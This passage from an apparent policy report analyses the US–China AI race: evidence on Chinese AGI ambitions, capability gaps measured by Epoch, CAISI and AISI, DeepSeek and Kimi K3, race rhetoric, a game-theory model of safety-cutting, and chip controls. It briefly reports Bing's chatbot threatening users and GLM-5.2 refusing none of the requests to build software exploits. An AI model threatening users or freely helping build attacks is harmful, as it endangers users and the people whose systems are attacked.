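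The evidence of influence is strongest where one document repeats another. The Senate roadmap cites the NSCAI as the source of its $32 billion figure. Congress put 13 provisions based on the commission's advice into a single defence act, and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, announced that his amendments to the 2021 bill drew on its recommendations. Meetings, donations and job changes are weaker evidence. They show that Schmidt and his colleagues could get legislators to listen, but the legislators may have sought them out because they already agreed.

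No one can know what Congress would have done without Schmidt. Chipmakers also lobbied for the subsidies, a chip shortage had closed car factories in members' districts, and the Chinese government's conduct persuaded many people who had never heard of the NSCAI. The 2022 export controls are hard to explain by business interests alone, because the administration imposed them even though Nvidia and American makers of chip equipment stood to lose billions of dollars in sales.

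## Was China racing, and how far behind was it?

Before 2025, people in Washington used the word "race" for four separate claims about China: that its government wanted to lead in AI, that its government was trying to build AGI first, that its best models were close behind America's, and that the country was ahead in using AI, especially in its armed forces. The evidence in 2024 strongly supported the claim that the government wanted to lead, but gave much less support to the one about AGI. Many specialists overestimated how far behind Chinese models were. The public evidence on military use was too thin to show who was ahead.

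### What China's leaders wanted

Xi Jinping made clear that he wanted China to lead in AI. In October 2018, a year after the State Council published its plan for 2030, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership committee, that AI was a strategic technology that would pull other industries along. In May 2021 he told a meeting of scientists that innovation had become the main battleground in the rivalry between states. The USCC was therefore right to write in 2024 that China sought global dominance in AI, but it listed chips, aviation, batteries and robotics in the same sentence. A government can want to lead in AI, as it does in electric cars, without expecting a single winner.

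The best case that China was pursuing AGI came from William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at CSET, who read the Chinese-language research. *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) identified 30 institutions working on machine learning, brain-inspired AI or links between brains and computers, and concluded that "general AI" was part of the national strategy. Later events seemed to support this conclusion. Zhu Songchun, who had left the University of California in 2020 to run a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, proposed in March 2023 that China give the field the priority it had once given its nuclear bombs and first satellite. A month later the Politburo told officials to attach importance to general AI, and in May Beijing's city government announced measures to support it.

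But Zhu was asking for a crash programme, and there is no public evidence that he got one. The Politburo called for attention to AI's risks in the same statement. The Chinese term for "general AI" also covers systems well short of AGI, as Ngor Luong later explained for the USCC.

Other specialists saw mainly industrial policy. *Full Stack* (2025), by Kyle Chan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, described state support at every level from chips to applications, most of it meant to strengthen the economy. In March 2024 the Chinese government launched an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through existing industries. In August 2025 the State Council added targets for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it set no date for AGI. Huang Ping, a scholar in Shenzhen, thinks China is better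 at commercialising inventions than at making them, and should resist "technological nationalism". His argument is translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*.

The government's conduct fits this second reading better. From August 2023 it made companies register chatbots and pass security reviews before offering them to the public, which delayed Chinese developers while American ones were releasing products freely. When Washington offered Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, Beijing let in only limited numbers to protect its own chipmakers. A government determined to reach AGI before anyone else would have taken every chip it could get. Chinese leaders may have decided that self-sufficiency was the surer way to win in the long run, but that would be a different contest from the sprint the USCC described.

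Some Chinese companies were openly trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese technology outlet in 2023 and again in 2024 that his goal was AGI rather than quick profits. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the work and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the export controls. In February 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI his company's primary objective and promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for computing over three years.

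Jacob Helberg's remark in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI" was true of a few Chinese companies. Someone could also have said that America was racing, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were, without meaning that the US government was. The Chinese Communist Party has much more power over Chinese firms than any president has over American ones, and it could have turned a private effort into a national one. But in 2024 it had not visibly done so, and DeepSeek was not yet one of the companies it favoured most.

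Chinese officials have since sounded both more worried and more ambitious. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and that American models could help them find and exploit software flaws, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### Two or three years behind?

Testers can measure the gap in months in two ways. They can find the age of the American model that performs as well as the best Chinese one, or they can wait to see how long Chinese developers take to match the best American one. The two results may differ widely when progress is uneven.

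In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Americans were overrating Chinese AI. Toner worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board, and Xiao and Ding had studied Chinese language models together. They wrote because opponents of regulation had been telling Congress that any new rules would let China win. Ding had been making a similar case for years. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported his view that China's abilities were exaggerated.

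They wrote that Chinese researchers had told them the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. They also argued that Chinese developers depended on research published abroad, so progress in China would slow if the leading developers slowed down. American export controls limited China's supply of chips, and censorship made it riskier to release a chatbot there. Publicity had also hidden the weakness of some Chinese models. Wu Dao 2.0, a model from a Beijing institute, made headlines in 2021 because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but few people ever used it.

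The estimate of "two or three years" was defensible in mid-2023, though on the high side. The best Chinese models at the time probably fell somewhere between GPT-3, from 2020, and the model behind the first ChatGPT, from late 2022. But the estimate was wrong as a guide to how long China would need to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the USCC's staff found that two Chinese models had matched it on some measures by June 2024, 15 months later.

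The research group Epoch AI has the most consistent record of the gap, based on an index that combines the results of many capability tests. It found that every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Because Epoch used the same method throughout, its figures are better evidence than any estimate experts gave at the time.

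Many of those estimates overstated the gap. In 2024 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who was well placed to know, still put Chinese firms two years behind. That December, Eric Schmidt said he too used to think America was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in six months. China was still behind, and Schmidt may have been late to notice that the gap had been closing since the spring.

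The other parts of the 2023 essay have held up better. Liang had money but complained about the shortage of chips. The slipstream argument is partly right. DeepSeek published original methods that American researchers studied closely, which Toner, Xiao and Ding had given readers no reason to expect. But Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract the abilities of its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). If that is accurate, Chinese firms were still relying heavily on the leader.

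The essay's conclusion, that the United States could regulate AI without letting China take the lead, doesn't depend on China being two or three years behind. Chinese companies narrowed the gap while working under stricter rules than American companies did, which suggests that moderate regulation slows companies less than its opponents had claimed.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, only four months after OpenAI had shown the first such model, o1-preview. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model.

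A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in a day. Investors were reacting largely to DeepSeek's report that it had trained V3, the model on which R1 was built, for $5.6 million. That figure covered only the rent of the chips for the final training run. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of thousands of processors, so comparing it with an American company's whole budget was misleading.

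Experts disagreed about how much had changed. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said in March 2025 that China had been six to nine months behind in everything but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek's V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. Both had interests at stake, since Lee ran a Chinese AI company and Amodei was competing with DeepSeek and wanted tighter chip controls.

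The rest of 2025 supported Amodei's view more than Lee's. In December DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored 144.6 on the Epoch AI index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 more than eight months earlier, in March, and by November Google had reached 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek had copied the idea of a reasoning model very quickly, but it could not keep the gap small once American companies put far more computing power into their own reasoning models.

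The Trump administration drew a more sweeping conclusion. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The results showed that America led, but "dominates" overstates a lead of about eight months.

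### The measurements of 2026

CAISI has since published its method. For its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) borrowed a technique from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. The chance that a model solves a task then depends only on the difference between the two:

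p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The closest American match for DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 appeared only about two months behind. The difference from CAISI's estimate comes mostly from the type of task. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% against 100% for GPT-5.5. But when CAISI had the models rewrite programs in another language, using tasks it had never published, V4 scored 44% against 78%. Private tests are more trustworthy because developers can train a model on public ones, deliberately or by accident. CAISI also chose its tests before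 it saw the results. But it is part of a department that promotes American AI, so it matters that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its own measurements. AISI tested the two leading Chinese open-weight models on 70 hacking tasks and found smaller gaps than the six to ten months it had found for open models in 2025. CAISI's results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) were similar.

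| Chinese model | Tester and subject | American equal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI, hacking | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI and AISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* A more cautious estimate in the AI newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to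 five months, down from six to nine.

Moonshot's own figures don't show that China had caught up. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, but beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. The British and American institutes found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that a provisional score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly where the trend in Chinese models predicted, which would mean that Moonshot had only kept pace with that trend, and with an unusually large model.

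Later events also count against the claim. The Associated Press reported, in the article carried by ABC News, that K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July but ninth by September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. The gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows when an American one does, so measuring it in the week of a big release gives a misleading answer.

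News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes China look closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. The fall is probably real, but when models approach full marks on a test, the best one has little room to show its lead. The three points between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 in mathematics would count as a 3% gap, though the two models were far apart on harder tasks.

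All these comparisons cover only released models, and American developers are known to have stronger unreleased ones. The gap between the two countries' best systems is therefore probably larger than the gap outsiders can measure, unless Chinese firms are also holding back stronger models. That is less likely because they publish almost everything.

### Was China a peer?

In March 2021, the NSCAI called China a peer in many areas, but China was not yet a peer in language models, which turned out to matter most. GPT-3 was nine months old and no Chinese laboratory had released anything equal to it, although Huawei and the institute behind Wu Dao announced models of similar or greater size within a few months. The commissioners' mistake is understandable, because few people in 2021 expected language models to become more important than facial recognition and payments, where China was strong.

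The description fits Chinese models better now. Gregory and Hammond, writing in American Affairs, treat it as conventional wisdom that the United States has no peer competitor in AI outside China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Within 18 months, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were each China's most admired laboratory for a time, so holding back any one of them would have achieved little.

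China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American firms control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese firms about 10%. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China cannot close this gap quickly, even with smuggled chips, because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has difficulty making advanced ones.

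The United States also invested much more in AI than China did, though the size of the gap depends on what is counted. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $67 billion in 2023 and $109 billion in 2024, against $8 billion and $9 billion in China. Those figures exclude state funds and large companies' internal spending, both of which matter a great deal in China. Using a broader measure, Bank of America estimated China's capital spending on AI in 2025 at $84 billion to $98 billion, more than half of it by the government. Even the higher figure is little more than a quarter of the $350 billion that four American companies invested that year.

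Chinese developers have made up for some of the gap in computing by training models more efficiently. By Epoch AI's estimates, Elon Musk's company xAI used about 100 times as much computation to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3. Grok 3 scored about two points higher on the capability index in early 2025, which is within the margin of error. xAI was unusually inefficient, and Anthropic used only about ten times as much computation as DeepSeek for a better model. But the comparison shows why the 2022 chip controls could widen the gap in computing more than the gap in models.

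### What a lead of months is worth

How much an American lead over China matters depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly companies adopt it, as well as on the length of the lead. A seven-month lead would hardly affect the economy if AI improved steadily and companies took years to absorb it, because most firms would not be using the newest model anyway. But the same lead could be decisive if AI started to improve itself rapidly, as Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted.

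Ding argues that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he examined three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in synthetic chemicals before 1914, but the United States built the strongest economy by spreading machine tools and standard parts through its factories. Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet American businesses got more from computers. He found that the countries that gained most had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could apply a general technology in many industries.

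By that standard, Ding thinks China is weaker than its laboratories suggest. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding points to China's limited adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. Others had assumed the opposite because Chinese cities were full of facial recognition cameras and people routinely paid by phone. Both are impressive uses of technology, but phone payments, for example, do not make factories or hospitals much more productive.

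Surveys from before 2025 give some support to both views. In a 2024 survey of 1,600 managers worldwide by the software company SAS, 83% of those in China said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States, but only 19% of the Chinese said they had put it fully into operation, compared with 24% of the Americans. Since then Chinese consumers have adopted AI very quickly. Official figures show 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier. The strongest evidence against Ding's view is China's lead in industrial robots. It installed 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world put together, while the United States installed 34,000. Most of those robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, but factories that already have robots, and engineers to run them, will find it easier to use better software.

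A model can also score well without bringing its maker much money or many users. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was six months behind the American frontier, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while OpenAI had about $13 billion. CAISI also found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month. Companies with more chips can also serve more customers or run more copies of a model on a difficult problem, and no measure of the gap in months includes that advantage.

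The objection to Ding is that AI may spread faster than electricity or machine tools did, which would give its inventor a larger advantage. A company can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, and a sufficiently capable system could do some of the engineers' work of fitting it into a business. Ding's theory rests on only three historical cases, and none involved a technology that could do this. Still, many offices have been slow to adopt AI since 2023, which suggests that his argument will hold for some years at least.

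Armies have even more trouble adopting AI, and less is known about their progress. Fedasiuk, then at CSET, and two colleagues examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), they estimated that it spent at least $1.6 billion a year on such systems, about as much as the Pentagon. That is stronger evidence that China was a peer than anything the NSCAI published. But Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, read dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that the experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and weak testing. Many thought the United States was ahead. American officers were saying similar things about their own forces, and both groups were partly arguing for bigger budgets.

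Among the military uses of AI, hacking is where a lead of a few months is easiest to interpret. When an American company builds a model that can break into well-defended systems, defenders have until a rival matches it to fix the flaws it finds. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model about four months after the American model's release. Because GLM-5.2 was open-weight, criminals everywhere gained access to the same abilities as the Chinese army. In CAISI's tests, it refused none of the requests to develop working attacks on software.

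Theft could shorten China's lag further. The company Gladstone AI reported in April 2025 that Chinese agents had almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States, according to The Washington Times. Gladstone based this on interviews with laboratory staff and intelligence officers, and outsiders cannot check it. But stealing a leading model's weights would close the whole gap at once, so better security at American data centers might protect the lead for longer than a faster training program would.

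## Did talk of a race help to cause one?

Before 2025, the Chinese government wanted to lead in AI but was not visibly trying to build AGI ahead of the United States. Some critics of the race framing fear that American officials could gradually create a race by describing one that does not yet exist. Such talk, they say, gives Beijing a reason to race and Americans a reason to neglect safety.

### How the prophecy could fulfil itself

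Talk of a race could help cause one through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Chinese leaders might want only a strong AI industry, but hear an American commission warn that the first country to reach AGI will have a permanent advantage, and watch Washington cut off the chips that AGI would require. Even if they don't believe the forecast, if they think Americans believe it and will act on it, the prudent course is to buy more computing power, keep research secret and spend less time on checks. American analysts then take the new spending as proof that China was racing all along. All this can happen without anyone lying, and afterwards it is very hard to tell whether the first warning was right.

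Warnings about the race framing are about as old as the framing itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the dangers of race talk separately from those of an actual race. They thought that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. They finished the paper in November 2017, a month before the White House named China as an opponent in its National Security Strategy. A CNAS commentary (2019) went further, calling the perception of a race the real danger for each country because it would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems".

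Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). That is broadly right, though Zhu Songchun had called for a Chinese crash programme in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the claim about China but did not reject all of the logic behind the race. He found it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

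This makes the argument stronger, because the people most likely to race are those who expect the winner to take everything. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the same expectation makes a race extremely dangerous, because a rival that is losing has a strong reason to fight.

### A model of two teams

The half of the objection that concerns safety has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

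- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- **µ** is the importance of capability. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot of ground by skimping on safety.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

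Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. Suppose that one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting the other team win. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/2. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

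s × e / µ = 1/2, so s = µ / 2e = 0.5

Both teams therefore choose half the maximum level of safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither wants this result, since each would be just as likely to win if both chose the maximum.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
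| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 75% |

Critics of race talk can point to the middle column. If officials persuade people that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, they raise e, and the teams take more risks. Exaggerating a rival's progress can also make a team take more risks. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If someone convinces it that its lead is only 0.3, it halves its safety level, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

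But people who want a large American lead can use the same formula, because doubling the lead (Δ) improves the leader's safety as much as halving the enmity (e). On this view, the chip controls could have made AI safer by widening the gap. However, the controls may also have increased enmity, and if a policy doubles both the lead and the enmity, the leader takes exactly as many precautions as before.

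The result depends heavily on the assumption that only the first AI matters. It also assumes that any gain in safety means an equal loss of speed, which Jake Sullivan denied when he argued in 2024 that safeguards would help agencies move faster. It assumes that the teams know exactly how risky their systems are, whereas real developers disagree about this, and one that thinks the danger is tiny will cut corners even if it has no enemies. Finally, it assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others'. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects to the whole idea of a race partly because "AI knowledge is leaky" and competitors copy it rapidly. If Chinese developers partly depend on American advances, a slowdown at the American frontier slows both countries, and the leader has less to fear from being careful.

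The model also takes enmity as given, so it can't show whether speeches increase it. Answering that question requires looking at what people did.

### Beijing's response to the chip controls

Chinese leaders worried about depending on foreign technology long before BIS wrote the October 2022 rule. The central government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of buying 70% of core components and materials from domestic suppliers within ten years. Xi Jinping said in April 2016 that relying on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. The Obama White House had not yet published its reports on AI, and few people in Washington were talking about an AI race.

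Some of what followed was a reaction to earlier American restrictions. In May 2018, weeks after BIS cut off the telecommunications firm ZTE, Xi told scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. The government set up a second chip fund, of about 204 billion yuan, in October 2019, five months after BIS restricted Huawei. A year later the Party's leaders made technological self-reliance a central aim of the next five-year plan.

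Xi called for victory in the battle over core technologies on 16 October 2022, nine days after BIS announced the new controls. The speech was the main report to a Party congress and officials had been drafting it for months, so it may not have been a response to the controls, although several writers have treated it as one. Clearer responses came later. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December. In March 2023 Xi, who rarely criticised the United States by name in public, accused Western countries "led by the United States" of containing, encircling and suppressing China. The Party created a new commission to direct science and technology that same month.

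China's third chip fund, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It was 69% larger than the second fund, which had been 47% larger than the first. Beijing was already raising its spending before the controls, and raised it faster afterwards. The controls may also have helped the fund keep its political support. In the summer of 2022, anti-corruption officials were investigating several of its managers, and Chinese leaders had good reason to doubt that the money had been well spent.

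Chinese officials also began to use export controls. From August 2023 they required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. They announced controls on graphite three days after BIS tightened its rules that October. BIS tightened its rules again on 2 December 2024, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation feed each other, and the dates support that description well.

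They are much weaker evidence for the claim about race talk. Beijing was responding to the loss of chips and machines, and would surely have done so even if American officials had never used the word "race". The talk could still have made things worse. A Chinese official who believed that Washington meant to hold back the whole economy could quote Sullivan's 2022 speech about keeping the largest possible lead. But it is hard to identify a Chinese policy that resulted from the speech and would not have followed from the rule alone.

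The most direct testimony about the effect of such language comes from 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference at the time. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant there said the opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, made after the period this report covers, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared.

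American talk of a race did not obviously weaken Chinese policy on AI safety before then. Beijing introduced its security reviews for chatbots ten months after the October 2022 controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke noted in The Wire China that a 2024 Party resolution, which Xi helped to draft, proposed a system for overseeing AI security.

### Safety in American companies and agencies

American companies had been using China as an argument against regulation for years. At a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take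 the lead on AI".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Opponents had clearly used race language in their campaign, but they had also made many other arguments, about start-ups, open models and jobs in California, and there is little sign that the race language decided the result.

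Talk of a race could also be used to raise money. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, says that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. No such project has come to light, and one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

When American companies hurried, they were usually competing with one another. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that soon began threatening users and declaring love to them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had anything as good. In May 2024, with two other Californian companies, Google and Anthropic,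 close behind, OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week, according to The Washington Post. It acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o was a smaller advance and perhaps needed less testing, but shorter testing is what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would predict when a leader's margin shrinks.

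The evidence from government agencies is mixed. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. She said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon missed the deadline. It kept its existing rules on autonomous weapons, and there is no public evidence that it skipped tests to try to finish on time. In the same period, Biden's officials called for speed while writing new safeguards for AI in national security.

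Race language had a more visible effect once Trump returned to office. His AI adviser David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 had proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But Republicans had promised in July 2024, six months before R1, to revoke the order, and their platform attacked it for "Radical Leftwing ideas". Competition with China was therefore a convenient extra reason to do what they already planned.

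### The missile gap

People who think the AI race was invented often compare it with the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials, journalists and senators warned that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1958 intelligence analysts estimated that they could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign.

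Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had hardly any long-range missiles. In September 1961 the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower still. Although the United States was ahead, Kennedy's administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had built more land-based missiles than the Americans. The false gap was one cause of this buildup, and another was that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of their humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

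In the AI debate, the closest parallel to the missile gap is Jacob Helberg's claim in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, for which the USCC published no evidence. Both cases also show how a programme can outlive the fear that started it. But believers in the missile gap thought that the rival was pulling ahead, while most Americans who talked about an AI race thought that their own country led and might be caught. Those Americans also had better grounds for worry, because Chinese models turned out to be closer to American ones than many experts had thought, whereas the Soviet Union turned out to have far fewer missiles than the experts had estimated.

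The rivals behaved differently as well. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Chinese State Council, by contrast, admitted weaknesses in AI in its 2017 plan. Satellite photographs could also settle how many missiles the Soviets had. They can't show whether Xi has decided to build AGI, although anyone can test a Chinese model that is open to the public.

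### Sullivan's defence

Defenders of the race framing reply that China's ambitions came first. They are right about chips and industrial leadership, as the 2014 fund and the plans of 2015 and 2017 show. Their argument is much weaker for AGI, because nobody has identified a Chinese decision to race for AGI that predates American talk of such a race.

Jake Sullivan gave his own defence in the summer of 2025, six months after leaving the White House, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that China was the only country with the means to compete with the United States and the ambition to surpass it. He cited its enormous military build-up and the Chinese malware found in American infrastructure. He argued that advanced chips help to build military and intelligence advantages, so it is common sense to keep them from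 a serious competitor. He also repeated BIS's point about military-civil fusion.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked whether China might see the controls as Japan had seen the American oil embargo of 1941, which preceded its attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan answered that a limit on the best chips was far narrower than an oil embargo, and that he had seen no sign of Beijing deciding to go to war over the chip controls. He also saw "a pretty deep tension" in the critics' position, because those who say the controls provoke China also tend to say the controls don't work.

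His first answer is persuasive about war. But critics mostly make the smaller claim that the controls made Beijing compete harder, and the chip funds suggest they did. The tension he described is not a real contradiction, because a policy can anger a rival without stopping it, which would be the worst outcome. Labenz himself thought the controls were working, at least for the time being.

Sullivan's language in the interview was inconsistent. He said that he would like the United States to "win that race" to powerful AI, but later said that there would be no end state in which one side wins and the other loses. He called competition a "chronic condition" for the two countries to manage, as he thought Biden had done by pairing it with talks. When Labenz asked whether both governments should renounce strategic dominance, Sullivan replied that some uncertainty was better than "explicit declarations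 one way or the other". That is sensible advice and close to what critics of race talk want, but it fits badly with his 2022 speech.

He said that he took the risk of losing control of AI seriously but felt less equipped to answer it than more immediate questions. He did not argue, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, that a lead would give America time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack first, and that an American government would want to use the lead that way. The second objection is harder to answer. America did lead China before 2025, but no official proposed using any of that lead for a pause, and companies racing one another could not safely pause alone.

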